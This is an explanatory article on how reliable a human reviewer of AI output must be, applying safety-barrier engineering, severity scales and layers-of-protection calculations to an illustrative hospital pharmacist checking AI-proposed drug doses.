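# How reliable a human check on AI must be, given the harm if it fails

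## The person as a barrier between an AI error and harm

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having a person watch what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. For example, a radiologist looks at a head scan on which software has already marked suspect regions, and overrules the software if it has missed a bleed. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to address risks that remain after technical safeguards are applied. But Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that what oversight should involve is usually left unspecified.

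Engineers in the nuclear, chemical and oil industries have worked on a version of this problem for decades. They treat a safeguard, which may be a person, as a barrier between something going wrong and somebody getting hurt. They estimate how often the barrier fails, and require it to be more reliable when the possible harm is greater. Applying this method to a person who checks an AI system requires a few terms.

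### Who decides

In an AI-assisted decision, the AI system proposes and a person decides. Other arrangements give the person less to do. Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) place AI applications along a range in *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the consultancy DNV for Norway's offshore safety regulator. At the advisory end, software predicts that a machine will fail and an engineer decides whether to service it. Further along, software adjusts drilling equipment by itself, and people intervene only when something undesirable happens. At the autonomous end, an underwater vehicle navigates and inspects equipment on the seabed with nobody steering. The DNV team expects full autonomy to arrive first where a failure would do little damage. In medicine, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) already argue for moving further along the range in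 *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*.

These arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. In an assisted decision, the AI system's error causes no harm unless somebody approves the proposal, whereas the error of a system acting under supervision takes effect unless somebody notices in time. The assisted decision is safer in this respect, but approval may take only a single click, and people tend to accept a machine's output with too little checking, a habit known as automation bias.

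People often use the phrase "human in the loop" for different set-ups without distinguishing between them. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) sorts these set-ups into types and warns that many can fail in ways outside the human's control. Gaube and colleagues, whose paper came out of a 2025 interdisciplinary seminar, define oversight more narrowly, as something people do deliberately with the aim of "sufficiently mitigating risks" when an organisation uses AI for a particular job. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when necessary, and oversight succeeds if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The definition does not specify how much mitigation is sufficient.

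A human barrier is a person whose task is to stop an AI error before it causes harm. Human oversight is broader, and includes a developer who watches for declining accuracy over several months or a compliance officer who orders a model retrained. They can prevent future errors, but they can't stop one that has just appeared.

### The barrier model

Engineers who use the barrier model of accident prevention assume that things will go wrong however good their designs are. Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, traces this idea to the nuclear industry, which named it defence-in-depth, and to the "multiple protection layers" of chemical plants and refineries. Sklet notes that Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA), now named Havtil, had set requirements for barriers without clearly defining the word. The PSA's *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017) later defined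 a barrier as a measure intended to identify conditions that may lead to an accident, to stop or steer a chain of events, or to limit the damage.

PSA distinguishes barriers from what it calls a safe and robust solution, a design that prevents problems from arising. The distinction applies well to AI. A more accurate model is part of the design because it makes errors rarer. The person who checks the output is the barrier against the errors that remain, and improving the model does not by itself improve that person's checking.

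Safety engineers often draw causes, barriers and consequences as a bow-tie. The knot in the middle is the event they want to avoid, with its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and barriers on both sides. In the version that Markussen and colleagues drew for AI, the knot is a situation that has become unsafe because of data or a command from the AI system. On the left they put measures such as testing the model, monitoring its input data, and keeping it in an advisory role so that people take part in critical decisions. On the right they put manual override, independent controls, shutdown functions and rules that keep people out of the danger area. A person can therefore be a barrier on either side, depending on where the analyst places the knot, and in both cases comes between the AI's error and the harm.

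A barrier usually has several parts. The Norwegian rules, in Havtil's *§ 5 Barriers*, name elements of three kinds:

- technical elements, which are equipment and systems;
- organisational elements, which are personnel with defined roles and specific competence;
- operational elements, which are the actions those personnel must take.

PSA gives the example of a gas leak on a platform. Detectors trigger an automatic shutdown of production, and a control room operator can then release the pressure by hand. The control panel, relief valves and flare are technical elements, the operator is an organisational element, and starting the release is an operational element. PSA sums up the combination with the question "Who does what with which equipment?"

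Not everyone uses the terms the same way. Markussen and colleagues at one point give management models and procedures as examples of organisational elements, although their own list of definitions follows the regulator, PSA, which holds that a procedure may help people do the task but is not a barrier element. The stricter reading is more useful for AI, because a competent person with a defined task and working equipment might stop an error, while a policy document stating that a human reviews every output does not.

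Even so, PSA normally ranks passive barriers such as fire-resistant walls first, automatic ones second, and those that need human action last. Technical systems are always in place and can process many signals quickly, whereas people misread complex situations, make mistakes and act slowly. But people deal better with new patterns and unforeseen situations. This is the best engineering reason for using a person as a barrier behind an AI system, since some of the system's errors will be of a kind no designer listed in advance.

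### Counting the misses

Most AI outputs don't need to be stopped, so a human barrier matters only when a harmful AI error reaches the person who checks. Such an occasion is called a demand, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* describes as "an opportunity to act, and thus, to fail". The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the barrier fails on such an occasion.

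Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 AI outputs, 10 of which contain a harmful error. Only those 10 count as demands on the reviewer. If the reviewer stops nine of the errors and misses one, the observed probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 1 in 10, or 0.1. If the reviewer also approves all the good outputs, 999 of the 1,000 decisions are right, an accuracy of 99.9%. A reviewer who approved everything unread would still be 99% accurate, but would let through ten times as many harmful errors.

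The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the PFD, so a barrier with a PFD of 0.1 cuts the risk tenfold.

| PFD | Harmful errors that pass, out of 1,000 | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effective barrier) | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |

People can also be the source of the initial error. Chambers (2020), of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives an example in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*. Operators at a fuel depot line up the wrong tank once in 200 tries, a probability of 0.005. With 50 fillings a year, they make 0.25 errors a year, or one every four years. If a barrier that fails one time in ten (a PFD of 0.1) follows that error, the error causes an overfill once every forty years. In AI-assisted work, the AI system replaces the operators as the source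 of the error, and the person becomes the barrier.

Kenexis, a process safety consultancy, cautions in its explainer *Risk Reduction Factor* that risk reduction equals 1/PFD only under narrow conditions. That relationship could fail with a human checker who changes a correct output into a harmful one, because the PFD doesn't count the added harm. Gaube and colleagues cite studies in which human oversight did introduce errors and biases. A PFD is also an average over the errors that occur. If two kinds of error are equally common, and the checker misses one kind once in 100 times and the other half the time, the overall PFD is about 0.26, which matches neither kind's rate and would change if the mix did.

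### Where AI sits among the barriers

In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who work on safety technology at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, describe three roles AI could play in this existing system. An AI application can itself be a technical barrier element, for example by shutting down equipment as an accident develops. It can monitor other technical elements, detecting anomalies in data from across a facility. Or it can support people in safety-critical tasks, for example by diagnosing the state of the plant for an operator overwhelmed by alarms. In the monitoring and support roles, they class AI as a "performance shaping factor", meaning something that makes a barrier work better or worse.

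The AI system is not what the barrier has to stop in any of these roles. Ringstad and colleagues treat the hazards it creates as a set of pitfalls. Some are technical: a model's performance may decline as conditions move away from its training data, which may include plenty of normal operation but very few incidents. Others arise in the interaction, where operators may rely on the system too much or refuse to use it. The organisational ones include confusion over responsibilities and the gradual loss of skills that the software has taken over. For a person who checks AI output, the same system is both a support and a hazard, because a diagnosis it proposes shapes the operator's judgement even when the diagnosis is wrong.

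The paper also argues that proposed approaches to managing AI risk seem to over-rely on humans "as the ultimate barrier", on the assumption that oversight and meaningful control are possible and feasible. The evidence for this is thin, since the paper is conceptual, cites two publications for the point and doesn't test anyone's oversight. The engineering concern is still hard to dismiss. There is no further safeguard behind an ultimate barrier, so every error the person misses leads to harm, and an engineer designing such a system would want to know how often that happens.

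The DNV study partly supports the complaint. Markussen and colleagues expect detection to be, in many cases, the main challenge for the safe use of AI, especially where it depends on people. An AI system that meets a situation outside its training may raise no alarm, so the person gets no signal that they need to intervene. Small deviations are hard to spot however much the person knows. They add that as AI systems become more capable and complex, users become less able to monitor the systems reliably and understand their limits.

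### Being there and catching the error

Human barriers can still work, but a person's presence in a process is very weak evidence of how well they will perform in it. Gaube and colleagues list five preconditions for success. The relevant information must be available, and the person must notice it and interpret it correctly. The person must also have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible intervention must exist. Failure at any step can let the error pass, so a series of fairly reliable steps can still make a poor barrier. In an invented example where each precondition holds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the person would stop only about 59% of harmful errors, for a PFD of 0.41.

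Where the steps are missing, Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which the person has the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means. The trade association techUK (2026) similarly argues that, for high-stakes uses of AI, policymakers should ask whether the human involved could competently, reliably and with authority have changed the outcome, not just whether a human was involved. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues warn of a legal risk in the title of their paper, *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*. A commentary in JOLT Digest, the online companion to the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that a regulator who mandates a task that people cannot reliably perform is in effect mandating a breach of duty.

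Applying that last argument requires a threshold for reliability. A reviewer who misses one error in ten may be good enough for one task and far too unreliable for another. Norway's offshore rules call for verifiable performance requirements for both people and equipment, but PSA found in its inspections that companies had identified the human contribution only to a limited extent.

### A pharmacist and a dose

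A hospital might use an AI system to suggest a drug dose for each prescription, based on the patient's record, including weight, kidney function and other medicines. A pharmacist sees the suggestion beside the record and approves, corrects or rejects it. The hospital dispenses nothing until the pharmacist has approved. The screen and the lock on dispensing are the technical elements of this barrier. The pharmacist, who has the training and the authority to refuse, is the organisational element. The operational element is comparing the dose with the record and acting on a mismatch.

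Most of the suggestions are right, and some are wrong but harmless. A demand arises when the system suggests a dose that would harm the patient and the suggestion reaches the pharmacist. The suggestion looks like all the others, and if the pharmacist approves it, the barrier has failed, whether because of haste, a missing blood test or a number that seemed plausible.

A pharmacist checking an AI's work does the same task at the same screen for every prescription, but the harm from a missed error varies widely. One error might cause a day of nausea, while a tenfold overdose of a strong opioid can stop the patient's breathing. Telling the pharmacist to be careful doesn't set a requirement, and no person can catch every error. The requirement should state how often the pharmacist may miss an error, given the harm a miss would cause.

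## Severity: what would happen if the error passed

The severity of an AI error is the harm it would cause if the person checking the system's work missed it. For example, to rate the severity of a wrong opioid dose, a hospital assumes that the system has proposed the dose and the pharmacist has approved it, then considers what would happen to the patient.

Severity is separate from likelihood. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines severity as the size of a mishap's potential consequences, probability as how likely the mishap is, and risk as the combination of the two. A tenfold opioid overdose is equally severe whether the AI system proposes it once in ten years or every week. Separating severity from likelihood is especially useful for software, because experts disagree on how to calculate how often software will fail. *Characterization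 Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, suggests setting the probability of software failure to 1, then estimating the rest of the risk from other factors where possible.

Urgency is how soon somebody must act. An overdose that slowly destroys the kidneys may not be urgent, even though it is severe. A trivial request, such as swapping one antacid for another, may have to be dealt with before the ward round. A pharmacist in a hurry may miss more errors, but urgency does not change how much harm a missed error causes.

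An AI system may also display its confidence, an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Even when accurate, this estimate doesn't measure how much harm an error would do. A pharmacist who checked the suggestions with the lowest confidence first would leave a wrong opioid dose until last if the system had rated it most likely to be right.

Having a person check the output doesn't lower the severity of an error either. IMDRF advises manufacturers to categorise software before they add risk controls. If a hospital rated a lethal dose as moderate because a pharmacist would probably catch it, and then claimed that the pharmacist's check reduced the risk, it would be counting the check twice.

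### The military scale

A severity class is a band of harm that an organisation uses to set requirements. MIL-STD-882E has four, which it calls severity categories.

| Category | People | Environment | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
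| 3. Marginal | Injury or illness that costs one or more work days | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no work day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

Meeting any one of a row's criteria is enough. The categories come from the 2012 edition. The department issued an amended version in September 2023 as part of its work on reducing civilian harm (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *MIL-STD-882E*).

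The Department of Defense rates severity by what a mishap could result in, which is not always what usually results. Almost any drug error could kill somebody in unlucky circumstances, so analysts have to decide which outcomes are credible, and two careful analysts may disagree. Their decision matters because, for hazards in the top two severity categories, the department advises against relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. An instruction telling a pharmacist to check every dose is a procedure, so the department's advice would be not to rely on it alone for those hazards.

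The criteria for harm to people suit workers better than hospital patients. A single patient who spends a week in intensive care and recovers fully might count only as marginal, and lost work days mean little for a retired patient. The standard permits other definitions if the responsible authority formally approves them, so the hospital in the running example could keep the four category names and rewrite the criteria for patients.

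| Severity class | Harm to the patient | Example of a dosing error |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | A tenfold opioid overdose stops the patient's breathing |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability | Too much gentamicin, an antibiotic, damages the patient's hearing for good |
| Marginal | Temporary harm that needs treatment or a longer stay | Too much blood pressure medicine makes the patient faint |
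| Negligible | Discomfort that passes without treatment | A slightly high dose causes a day of nausea |

### The medical-software scale

IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) assigns software to a category from I (low impact) to IV (very high impact), based on both the patient's condition and how much the software influences the decision.

| What the software's information does | Non-serious situation | Serious situation | Critical situation |
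|---|---|---|---|
| Informs clinical management | I | I | II |
| Drives clinical management | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

A situation is critical if accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to prevent death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. It is serious if accuracy is vital to avoid unnecessary interventions, such as a biopsy, or if timely treatment is important to limit irreversible long-term consequences. It is non-serious if accuracy is important but not critical for limiting such consequences.

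The rows describe how the software's information is used. Software treats or diagnoses when a person or another device will act on its output immediately or soon. It drives clinical management when it helps guide the next test or treatment, and informs clinical management when its output triggers no immediate or near-term action. Software that reads brain scans to choose a treatment for acute stroke is in Category IV. A system that plans radiation treatment for a tumour is in Category III, and one that stores old blood pressure readings for a clinician is in Category I.

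The hospital's dosing system supports the safe use of medicines, a function that IMDRF classifies as driving clinical management. The system therefore falls in Category III when the patient's condition is critical, Category II when it is serious and Category I otherwise.

This scale has two weaknesses as a measure of severity. It rates the patient's condition, and the harm from an error can be much worse than the condition. IMDRF places a calculator of insulin doses for people with diabetes in Category II, on the grounds that treatment is not normally time-critical, but a large enough overdose of insulin can kill. (IMDRF also says that software for lay users in a serious situation, without professional support, belongs in the critical column. A calculator that patients use alone would then move up to Category III.)

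The scale also takes some human checking into account. Moving from "treat or diagnose" to "inform" lowers the category partly because more of the decision is left to a person, and the descriptions of serious and non-serious situations mention that users have a chance to detect a wrong recommendation. The category shouldn't be the starting point for working out how reliable that person must be, because it already depends partly on their catching errors. The hospital can use the IMDRF category to describe its software, but it should base severity on the harm a wrong dose would do.

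### The legal scale

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four risk levels, each with its own legal effect.

| Level | What it covers | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Practices that the Act prohibits | A ban |
| High risk | Certain regulated products and their safety components, and listed uses in eight areas | Detailed requirements, including human oversight |
| Limited risk | Systems such as chatbots and generators of deepfakes | Duties to disclose that AI is involved |
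| Minimal risk | Everything else | No specific duties for the system |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product, or the safety component of a product, that falls under listed EU product laws and needs a third-party assessment. Medical devices are among these products. The second covers uses in eight areas, which the website HumanXAI (2026) lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice. A system with one of these uses can be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets certain conditions. After a postponement, the high-risk rules will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to products from 2 August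 2028.

The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk level. This matches IMDRF's advice to categorise before adding controls.

The legal levels still make a poor severity scale. They aren't strictly ranked, since disclosure duties apply whatever the level, as the compliance company Secure Privacy points out. A chatbot that interviews job applicants could be high-risk and also have to identify itself as AI. Ringstad and colleagues object that the Act ties risk to threats to societal and human values, which differs from how safety engineers think of risk. In Norway's offshore rules, a major accident is an acute incident that leads to several serious injuries or deaths, serious harm to the environment or a major financial loss.

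The two ideas can therefore give opposite answers. In 2026 the EU agreed to ban "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, listed 2 December 2026 as the date the new prohibitions take effect. The ban puts these apps at the top of the legal scale although they cause no physical injury. Industrial machinery has moved down the legal scale, although it can injure workers as badly as before. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the same package of amendments exempted machinery from direct application of the AI Act and left the Commission to add AI requirements under the machinery rules instead.

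A system's legal level also depends on the intended purpose its provider describes. If the sales material presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk. Changing the sales material could therefore change the legal level without changing the harm from a single error. The hospital needs the legal level to know which duties apply, and the severity class to decide how often the pharmacist may miss an error.

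### What to classify

An organisation can give a severity class to a whole AI system, one output, or a run of outputs (all the outputs of some kind over a period). The choice is easy if every error would do similar harm, but the dosing system's errors range from trivial to lethal.

For software used across several conditions, IMDRF assigns the highest category that applies. This makes sense when a hospital is buying or designing the system, because the safeguards must be good enough for the lethal cases. But if every suggestion on the pharmacist's screen is marked with the highest category, the pharmacist will give an opioid no more attention than an antacid.

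An average failure rate can hide failures on the most severe errors. Suppose 1,000 harmful suggestions reach the pharmacist, of which 990 would cause nausea and 10 would kill. A pharmacist who stops 980 of the nausea-causing suggestions and none of the lethal ones has stopped 98% of the harmful errors. The overall probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.02, but for lethal doses it is 1. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) warn of this effect in AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. In their illustration, a system with 87% average accuracy may do well on routine work and fail unpredictably on the complex cases where most of the risk lies. They adapt the military categories to rate individual failures instead of the whole system.

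The hospital should classify each output by the worst credible dosing error for that drug in that patient. It has to do this before anybody knows whether the output is wrong, so the class can't depend on how alarming the proposed dose looks. If a patient needs much more blood thinner than the output proposes, the result could be a fatal clot, even though a low dose seems harmless.

### Small harms and repeated flaws

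An organisation should classify a whole run of outputs, rather than each one, when the harm lies in the total. For example, an AI system that checks suppliers' invoices might overpay by $40 on each of 300,000 invoices. Each overpayment is negligible on the military scale, but together they cost $12 million, which is above the catastrophic threshold. If the organisation looks only at single invoices, it will probably decide that nobody needs to check them. Giving every invoice the class of the total would make reviewers spend their days on $40 differences that a monthly comparison of accounts would reveal.

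The Department of Defense's risk matrix combines a mishap's severity with its probability, so a negligible mishap that happens frequently gets the same medium risk level as a catastrophic one that is improbable.

Small harms can also add up in one person. A dose slightly above what a patient's kidneys can handle may have no noticeable effect in a week but cause lasting damage over two years of repeat prescriptions, so the hospital should classify the whole course of treatment. Adding up harm across patients is harder. Money can be summed, but whether enough days of nausea are as bad as one death is a moral question that none of the three scales covers. It seems safer to report the number of people affected alongside the severity class than to convert one kind of harm into another.

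When one flaw causes errors in thousands of cases, the supplier should classify the flaw by everything it could affect. The hospital should still classify each output, so that the pharmacist knows what is at stake for the patient. IMDRF points out that an update may affect one patient or every installation in a country. Suppose an update makes the dosing system misread a unit in the kidney test and double the dose for every patient with failing kidneys. A pharmacist who treats the wrong doses as unrelated errors will correct one and see another an hour later, while colleagues elsewhere may approve others.

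The military standard similarly describes probability separately for one item and for a fleet. An event that is unlikely but possible in the life of one item can reasonably be expected somewhere in the fleet. A hospital that sees one strange dose in a year may reasonably think little of it, but a supplier with 400 such hospitals would see 400 strange doses that year.

Analysts must count the repetition only once. If 200 patients receive a doubled dose, the hospital can record 200 events that each harm one patient, or one event that harms 200. Doing both would exaggerate the risk. A single event is the better description when the harm spreads faster than anyone can respond, and separate events are better when the harm builds up over months and each case offers a new chance to notice the error.

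### Harm that can be undone

All else being equal, irreversible harm belongs in a higher class than reversible harm. On the military scale, a significant environmental impact is catastrophic if irreversible and critical if reversible. The class of a disability also depends on whether it is permanent.

Reversing a decision based on an AI system's output does not always undo its effects. A pharmacist can cancel an approved prescription, but that helps only until the patient takes the drug. A bank can reverse a wrongly refused mortgage after an appeal, but by then somebody else may own the house. The organisation should classify the output by the harm that would remain after the remedy it can realistically expect. If it lowers the class because the software has an undo button, it will set too weak a requirement for the person who approves the output.

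Some remedies work as further barriers and leave the severity of the error unchanged. Naloxone, an antidote, can restore the breathing of a patient who has had too much opioid, but only if somebody notices in time. The overdose therefore stays in the catastrophic class, and the hospital can count the nurse who watches the patient as a separate safeguard. Redesigning the process so that outcomes are reversible, however, can lower the severity itself.

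### Harm to rights

The Department of Defense defines a mishap by death, injury, illness, and damage to property or the environment, but not by violations of people's rights. A violation could still count as a monetary loss, which includes known fines, but then the severity of discriminating against a patient would depend on the size of the penalty.

IMDRF counts a loss of effectiveness as a possible harm, and gives the example of unwanted bias entering a decision-making system, whether or not the bias directly harms a patient. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) recommends a fundamental rights impact assessment before deploying a high-risk system, covering rights such as privacy, non-discrimination, freedom of expression and due process. The assessment can identify which rights are at stake, but an organisation still has to decide how bad each violation would be. Separate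 severity classes for rights violations, based on what the person loses and whether they can get it back, would avoid having to measure a wrongful arrest in lost work days.

Whether to classify the severity of a single output or of a run of outputs depends on which right is at stake. A wrongful arrest or a leaked medical file harms somebody through a single output, so that output needs its own class. Discrimination often shows only across many outputs. If the dosing system proposes slightly less pain relief for patients of one ethnic group, each dose may be within the normal range, and a pharmacist who reviews them one at a time has no reason to object. The run therefore needs a class too, but in addition to the class for single outputs, because a class for the run alone would leave a person facing wrongful arrest with no check suited to what they stand to lose.

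### Severity that the reviewer cannot see

The person who approves an output may not know what depends on it. A pharmacist may see a moderate dose of an ordinary drug, but not that the patient is pregnant, because the record doesn't show it. In other settings the output goes into another system, and the reviewer never learns what happens next. A reviewer who checks that an AI system copied a patient's weight correctly may think of this as clerical work, even though the dose depends on the weight.

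In a chain like this, the severity of an error in an early output is the harm it causes at the end of the chain. The draft EU guidelines take a similar approach. Cuatrecasas reports that a system cannot use the exemption from the high-risk level if it is part of a larger system, including an agentic one, whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual.

The organisation should assign each kind of output a severity class in advance, by tracing where the output goes, and show the class to the reviewer. If reviewers judge severity themselves, their level of care will depend on how serious the case looks, and a missing fact can make a dangerous error look routine. For example, if a drug could seriously harm a fetus and the hospital doesn't know whether the patient is pregnant, the hospital should use the class for a pregnant patient until it finds out.

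## From severity to a required reliability

To turn a severity class into a requirement, an organisation has to decide how often it will accept harm of that class (the tolerable frequency). It then estimates how often the harm would happen if nobody checked the AI system's proposals. Dividing the tolerable frequency by this estimate gives the required PFD, the largest share of harmful errors that the person checking may miss.

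### The calculation

The estimate starts with the number of decisions a year. Multiplying it by the AI error rate, the share of proposals with an error of the kind in question, gives the number of demands on the checker. The next factor is the chance that a passed error causes the harm, since not every one does. If other barriers could still stop the error, and they fail independently of the checker, their PFDs are also factors.

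Required PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ (decisions per year × AI error rate × chance that a passed error causes the harm × PFDs of other independent barriers)

Suppose the hospital's dosing system makes 100,000 proposals a year and one in 10,000 is potentially lethal. (All the hospital's figures here are invented.) Ten such proposals then reach the pharmacist each year. If one in ten patients given such a dose would die, the hospital would have one death a year without the pharmacist's check. It is prepared to accept 0.001 deaths a year, so the pharmacist can miss at most one in 1,000 of the potentially lethal proposals.

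The same system makes an error that would cause minor harm, such as a day of nausea, in one proposal in 1,000. Each of these errors causes harm unless the human check catches it. Without the check, there would be 100 cases a year, but the hospital is prepared to accept only ten.

| | Lethal error | Minor error |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals per year | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| AI error rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
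| Demands on the pharmacist per year | 10 | 100 |
| Chance that a passed error causes the harm | 10% | 100% |
| Harms per year with no check | 1 | 100 |
| Tolerable harms per year | 0.001 | 10 |
| Required PFD | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Severity affects the required reliability only through the tolerable frequency. This hospital accepts minor harm 10,000 times as often as death. But without a check, minor harm would also be 100 times as common as death, so the requirement for lethal errors is only 100 times stricter.

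That requirement is strict. Process safety analysts usually assume that a person's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 0.1, or one failure in every ten times the person is needed. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) accept this value without further calculation when conditions are good, in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*.

One error can cause more than one kind of harm. An opioid overdose that doesn't kill may leave the patient with brain damage. If that happened to three patients in ten, the hospital would have three such cases a year without a check. If it could tolerate 0.01 cases a year, the required PFD would be about 0.003. The hospital should do the calculation for each harm the error can cause and use the lowest PFD, which here is still 0.001, for deaths.

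A second barrier can relax the requirement. If a nurse who watches the patient fails to prevent the death one time in ten, the pharmacist's required PFD rises from 0.001 to 0.01. But the hospital has to check where its 10% chance of death came from. If that figure comes from wards where nurses rescue some patients, it already accounts for those rescues.

The AI error rate matters as much as anything the hospital decides about the pharmacist.

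| AI error rate compared with the example | Required PFD, lethal error | Required PFD, minor error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times higher | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| As in the example | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Ten times lower | 0.01 | 1 |

A required PFD of 1 means that nobody needs to check for that harm, although the pharmacist may still have to check the same proposals for lethal errors. The hospital can also run the calculation backwards. If it could count on a pharmacist to miss no more than one lethal error in ten, it would need an AI system that proposed a lethal dose no more than once in a million times.

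### Layers of protection analysis

Chemical engineers call this calculation layers of protection analysis (LOPA). Chambers writes that the Center for Chemical Process Safety and several companies, including Dow, developed it in the 1990s to work out how reliable automatic shutdown systems had to be. Some companies also used it to decide which hazards needed a fuller risk assessment. It became the recommended method for British fuel depots after December 2005, when a petrol tank at Buncefield, north of London, overflowed and the vapour exploded.

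The analyst takes one hazardous scenario, such as an overflowing tank, and estimates how often its causes would occur. The analyst then multiplies that frequency by the PFD of each existing layer of protection and compares the result with a target frequency. If the result is above the target, the analyst divides the target by the result to get the PFD that a further layer, such as the pharmacist, must have.

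*Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) describes a study of a gas compressor in which excess pressure could cause an explosion that killed two people in the compressor building. The study team set a target of one such explosion in ten million years. With the existing layers of protection, this explosion would have happened about once every 100 years, so the automatic shutdown needed a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.00001. Foord and colleagues see such a strict requirement as a sign that the plant relies too much on its shutdown system and needs redesigning. The same conclusion would apply to a hospital whose calculation requires a near-perfect pharmacist.

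An analyst can also set too lenient a requirement by looking at one cause at a time. Chambers, who has reviewed LOPA studies for more than 20 years, has seen many that covered only one cause of a scenario that had several. Other analysts calculate a requirement for each cause separately and keep the strictest, which is still too lenient because every cause adds to the risk of harm.

Of the ten lethal proposals in the hospital example, four might be caused by a wrong weight in the record, three by misread units and three by missed drug interactions. The wrong weights alone would cause 0.4 deaths a year without a check, giving a required PFD of 0.0025. A pharmacist who only just met that standard across all ten proposals would allow two and a half times as many deaths as the hospital had agreed to accept.

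### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, groups requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The table gives the bands as Foord and colleagues set them out. The last column applies to systems that have to work often or all the time.

| Level | PFD | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
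|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to under 0.1 | Over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to under 0.01 | Over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to under 0.001 | Over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to under 0.0001 | Over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to under 10⁻⁸ |

The pharmacist's requirement for minor errors, 0.1, falls just short of SIL 1. The requirement for lethal errors, 0.001, is at the strict end of SIL 2. Few industrial safeguards have to be that reliable. Foord and colleagues report that of the 300 safety functions on a fairly typical offshore gas platform, 281 needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2.

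The bands are useful for comparison, but a hospital shouldn't describe a pharmacist as "SIL 2". Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains that a SIL also includes requirements for how engineers design, build, test and maintain the system, including how many faults it must tolerate. Most of these requirements have no obvious meaning for a person. But HSE counts an operator as part of the safety system when the system depends on the operator to act, so the operator's misses count towards the system's PFD.

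### Rare and frequent demands

The standard has two columns of figures because equipment can fail long before anybody notices. Foord and colleagues use a car as an example. Airbags and anti-lock brakes work in low-demand mode. The driver rarely needs them, so one may stay broken for months without consequence. Steering and ordinary brakes work in high-demand or continuous mode, where a failure becomes obvious almost at once, often through an accident. The standard puts the boundary at one demand a year.

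In low-demand mode, the frequency of accidents is the frequency of demands multiplied by the PFD. The PFD of a device that fails silently depends on how often somebody tests it. If a valve seizes once in 50 years on average and engineers test it once a year, it will have been stuck for about six months by the time they find out. That is half a year in every 50, which gives a PFD of 0.01. In high-demand mode, the next demand comes before the next test, so accidents happen about as often as the device fails.

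Foord and colleagues show how far the two measures can diverge for a single device. The device fails once in 50 years and guards against two hazards, one arising 25 times a year and the other once in ten years. It reaches only SIL 1 against the frequent hazard but SIL 3 against the rare one, because the frequent demands act as a test every two weeks and lower its PFD to 0.0004.

By the standard's boundary, a pharmacist who meets ten lethal proposals a year is in high-demand mode. But people don't usually fail as valves do, because a pharmacist who misses one error may catch the next without any test or repair. For people, analysts therefore use a human error probability, the chance of failing on each occasion. Chambers (2016) notes in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* that this is generally considered the operator's equivalent of a PFD. Multiplying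 this probability by the number of demands gives the expected number of misses whether demands are rare or frequent, so the hospital's formula still works.

One exception is a miss whose cause persists. A pharmacist who thinks a drug's maximum dose is ten times higher than it is will miss every overdose of that drug until somebody corrects the belief. The mistaken belief is much more like the seized valve, and only a test or an accident will reveal it.

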